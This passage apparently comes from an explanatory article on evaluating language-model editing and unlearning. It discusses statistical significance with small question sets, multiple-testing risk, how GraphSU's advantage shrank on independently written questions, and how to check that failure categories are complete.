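A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the test doesn't establish drift, but 50 questions are too few to rule it out. With the same proportions in 200 questions, there would be 36 losses and 12 gains, and the probability of a difference that large occurring by chance would be below 0.001.

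The same fall in accuracy can give a different result. If the model had lost 6 answers and gained none, the probability would be about 0.03. Luo and colleagues compared 6 correct answers with 4. Even the most favourable split, two questions for editing and none against, would give a probability of 0.5.

Testing many categories raises the risk of a false alarm. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the probability that at least one gives a significant result by chance is $1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$. A tester should decide in advance which comparison matters most and treat the others as exploratory.

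### Are the categories complete?

A scheme with reliable labels and plenty of data can still miss a kind of failure its designers didn't think of. Khan and colleagues' work shows how large this effect can be for question types. Their method, GraphSU, looks for training examples related to the ones a developer wants removed, such as those that mention the same person by another name, and unlearns them too. They compared it with a version that removed only the original examples.

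They first tested both with question types from their own list, including paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank sentences and reversed questions. Then they had another language model write 736 new questions about the same 184 facts. That model saw only the original questions and answers, not the list. Both tests used GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. The table gives the percentage of answers that leaked the fact.

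| Questions and measure | Original examples only (%) | GraphSU (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own question types, original measure | 93.3 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| New questions, original measure | 96.2 | 93.5 | 2.7 |
| New questions, combined measure | 75.7 | 62.1 | 13.6 |

Nearly all of GraphSU's advantage disappeared on the original measure, which counts an answer as a leak if its meaning is close enough to that of the removed answer. Khan and colleagues emphasise the combined measure, which counts a leak if any of several other detectors finds one. GraphSU still helped by that measure, but far less than it appeared to in the first test.

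The new questions may have made both methods look worse than they are. The person who wrote the questions had seen the answers and could have included hints, which would be another case of a test supplying information. The original measure also seems lenient about what counts as a leak, because it detected leaks in over 90% of answers, compared with 62% to 76% for the combined measure. Neither problem would explain why GraphSU's advantage was so much larger on question types its designers had chosen.

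To check the failure categories, a tester can have people who haven't seen them write some of the questions, and have other people describe in their own words what is wrong with a sample of the answers. The tester then checks whether the existing categories cover those descriptions. The tester should develop the categories on half of the answers and count how many answers in the other half don't fit, because categories will fit the answers they were based on.

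The scheme also needs an "other" label. Ye and colleagues included one when they had a language model sort edited models' answers by how they reasoned, so that the judge wouldn't have to force unclear cases into a category. In the DNA example, the label would apply to an answer that gradually changes the subject from DNA to the history of Cambridge without stating anything false. It would also apply to an evasive answer that mentions neither date, because "failed edit" doesn't describe what the model did.

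The share of failures labelled "other" is worth reporting, with a few examples. If many of them have something in common, they need a new category, and the tester has to relabel the earlier answers using the new list. A share of zero is good evidence that the list is complete only if the sample is large. Even if all 100 failures in a sample fit the categories, the true share of failures that don't fit could still be about 3%. A different editing method might also fail in ways that none of those 100 answers showed.
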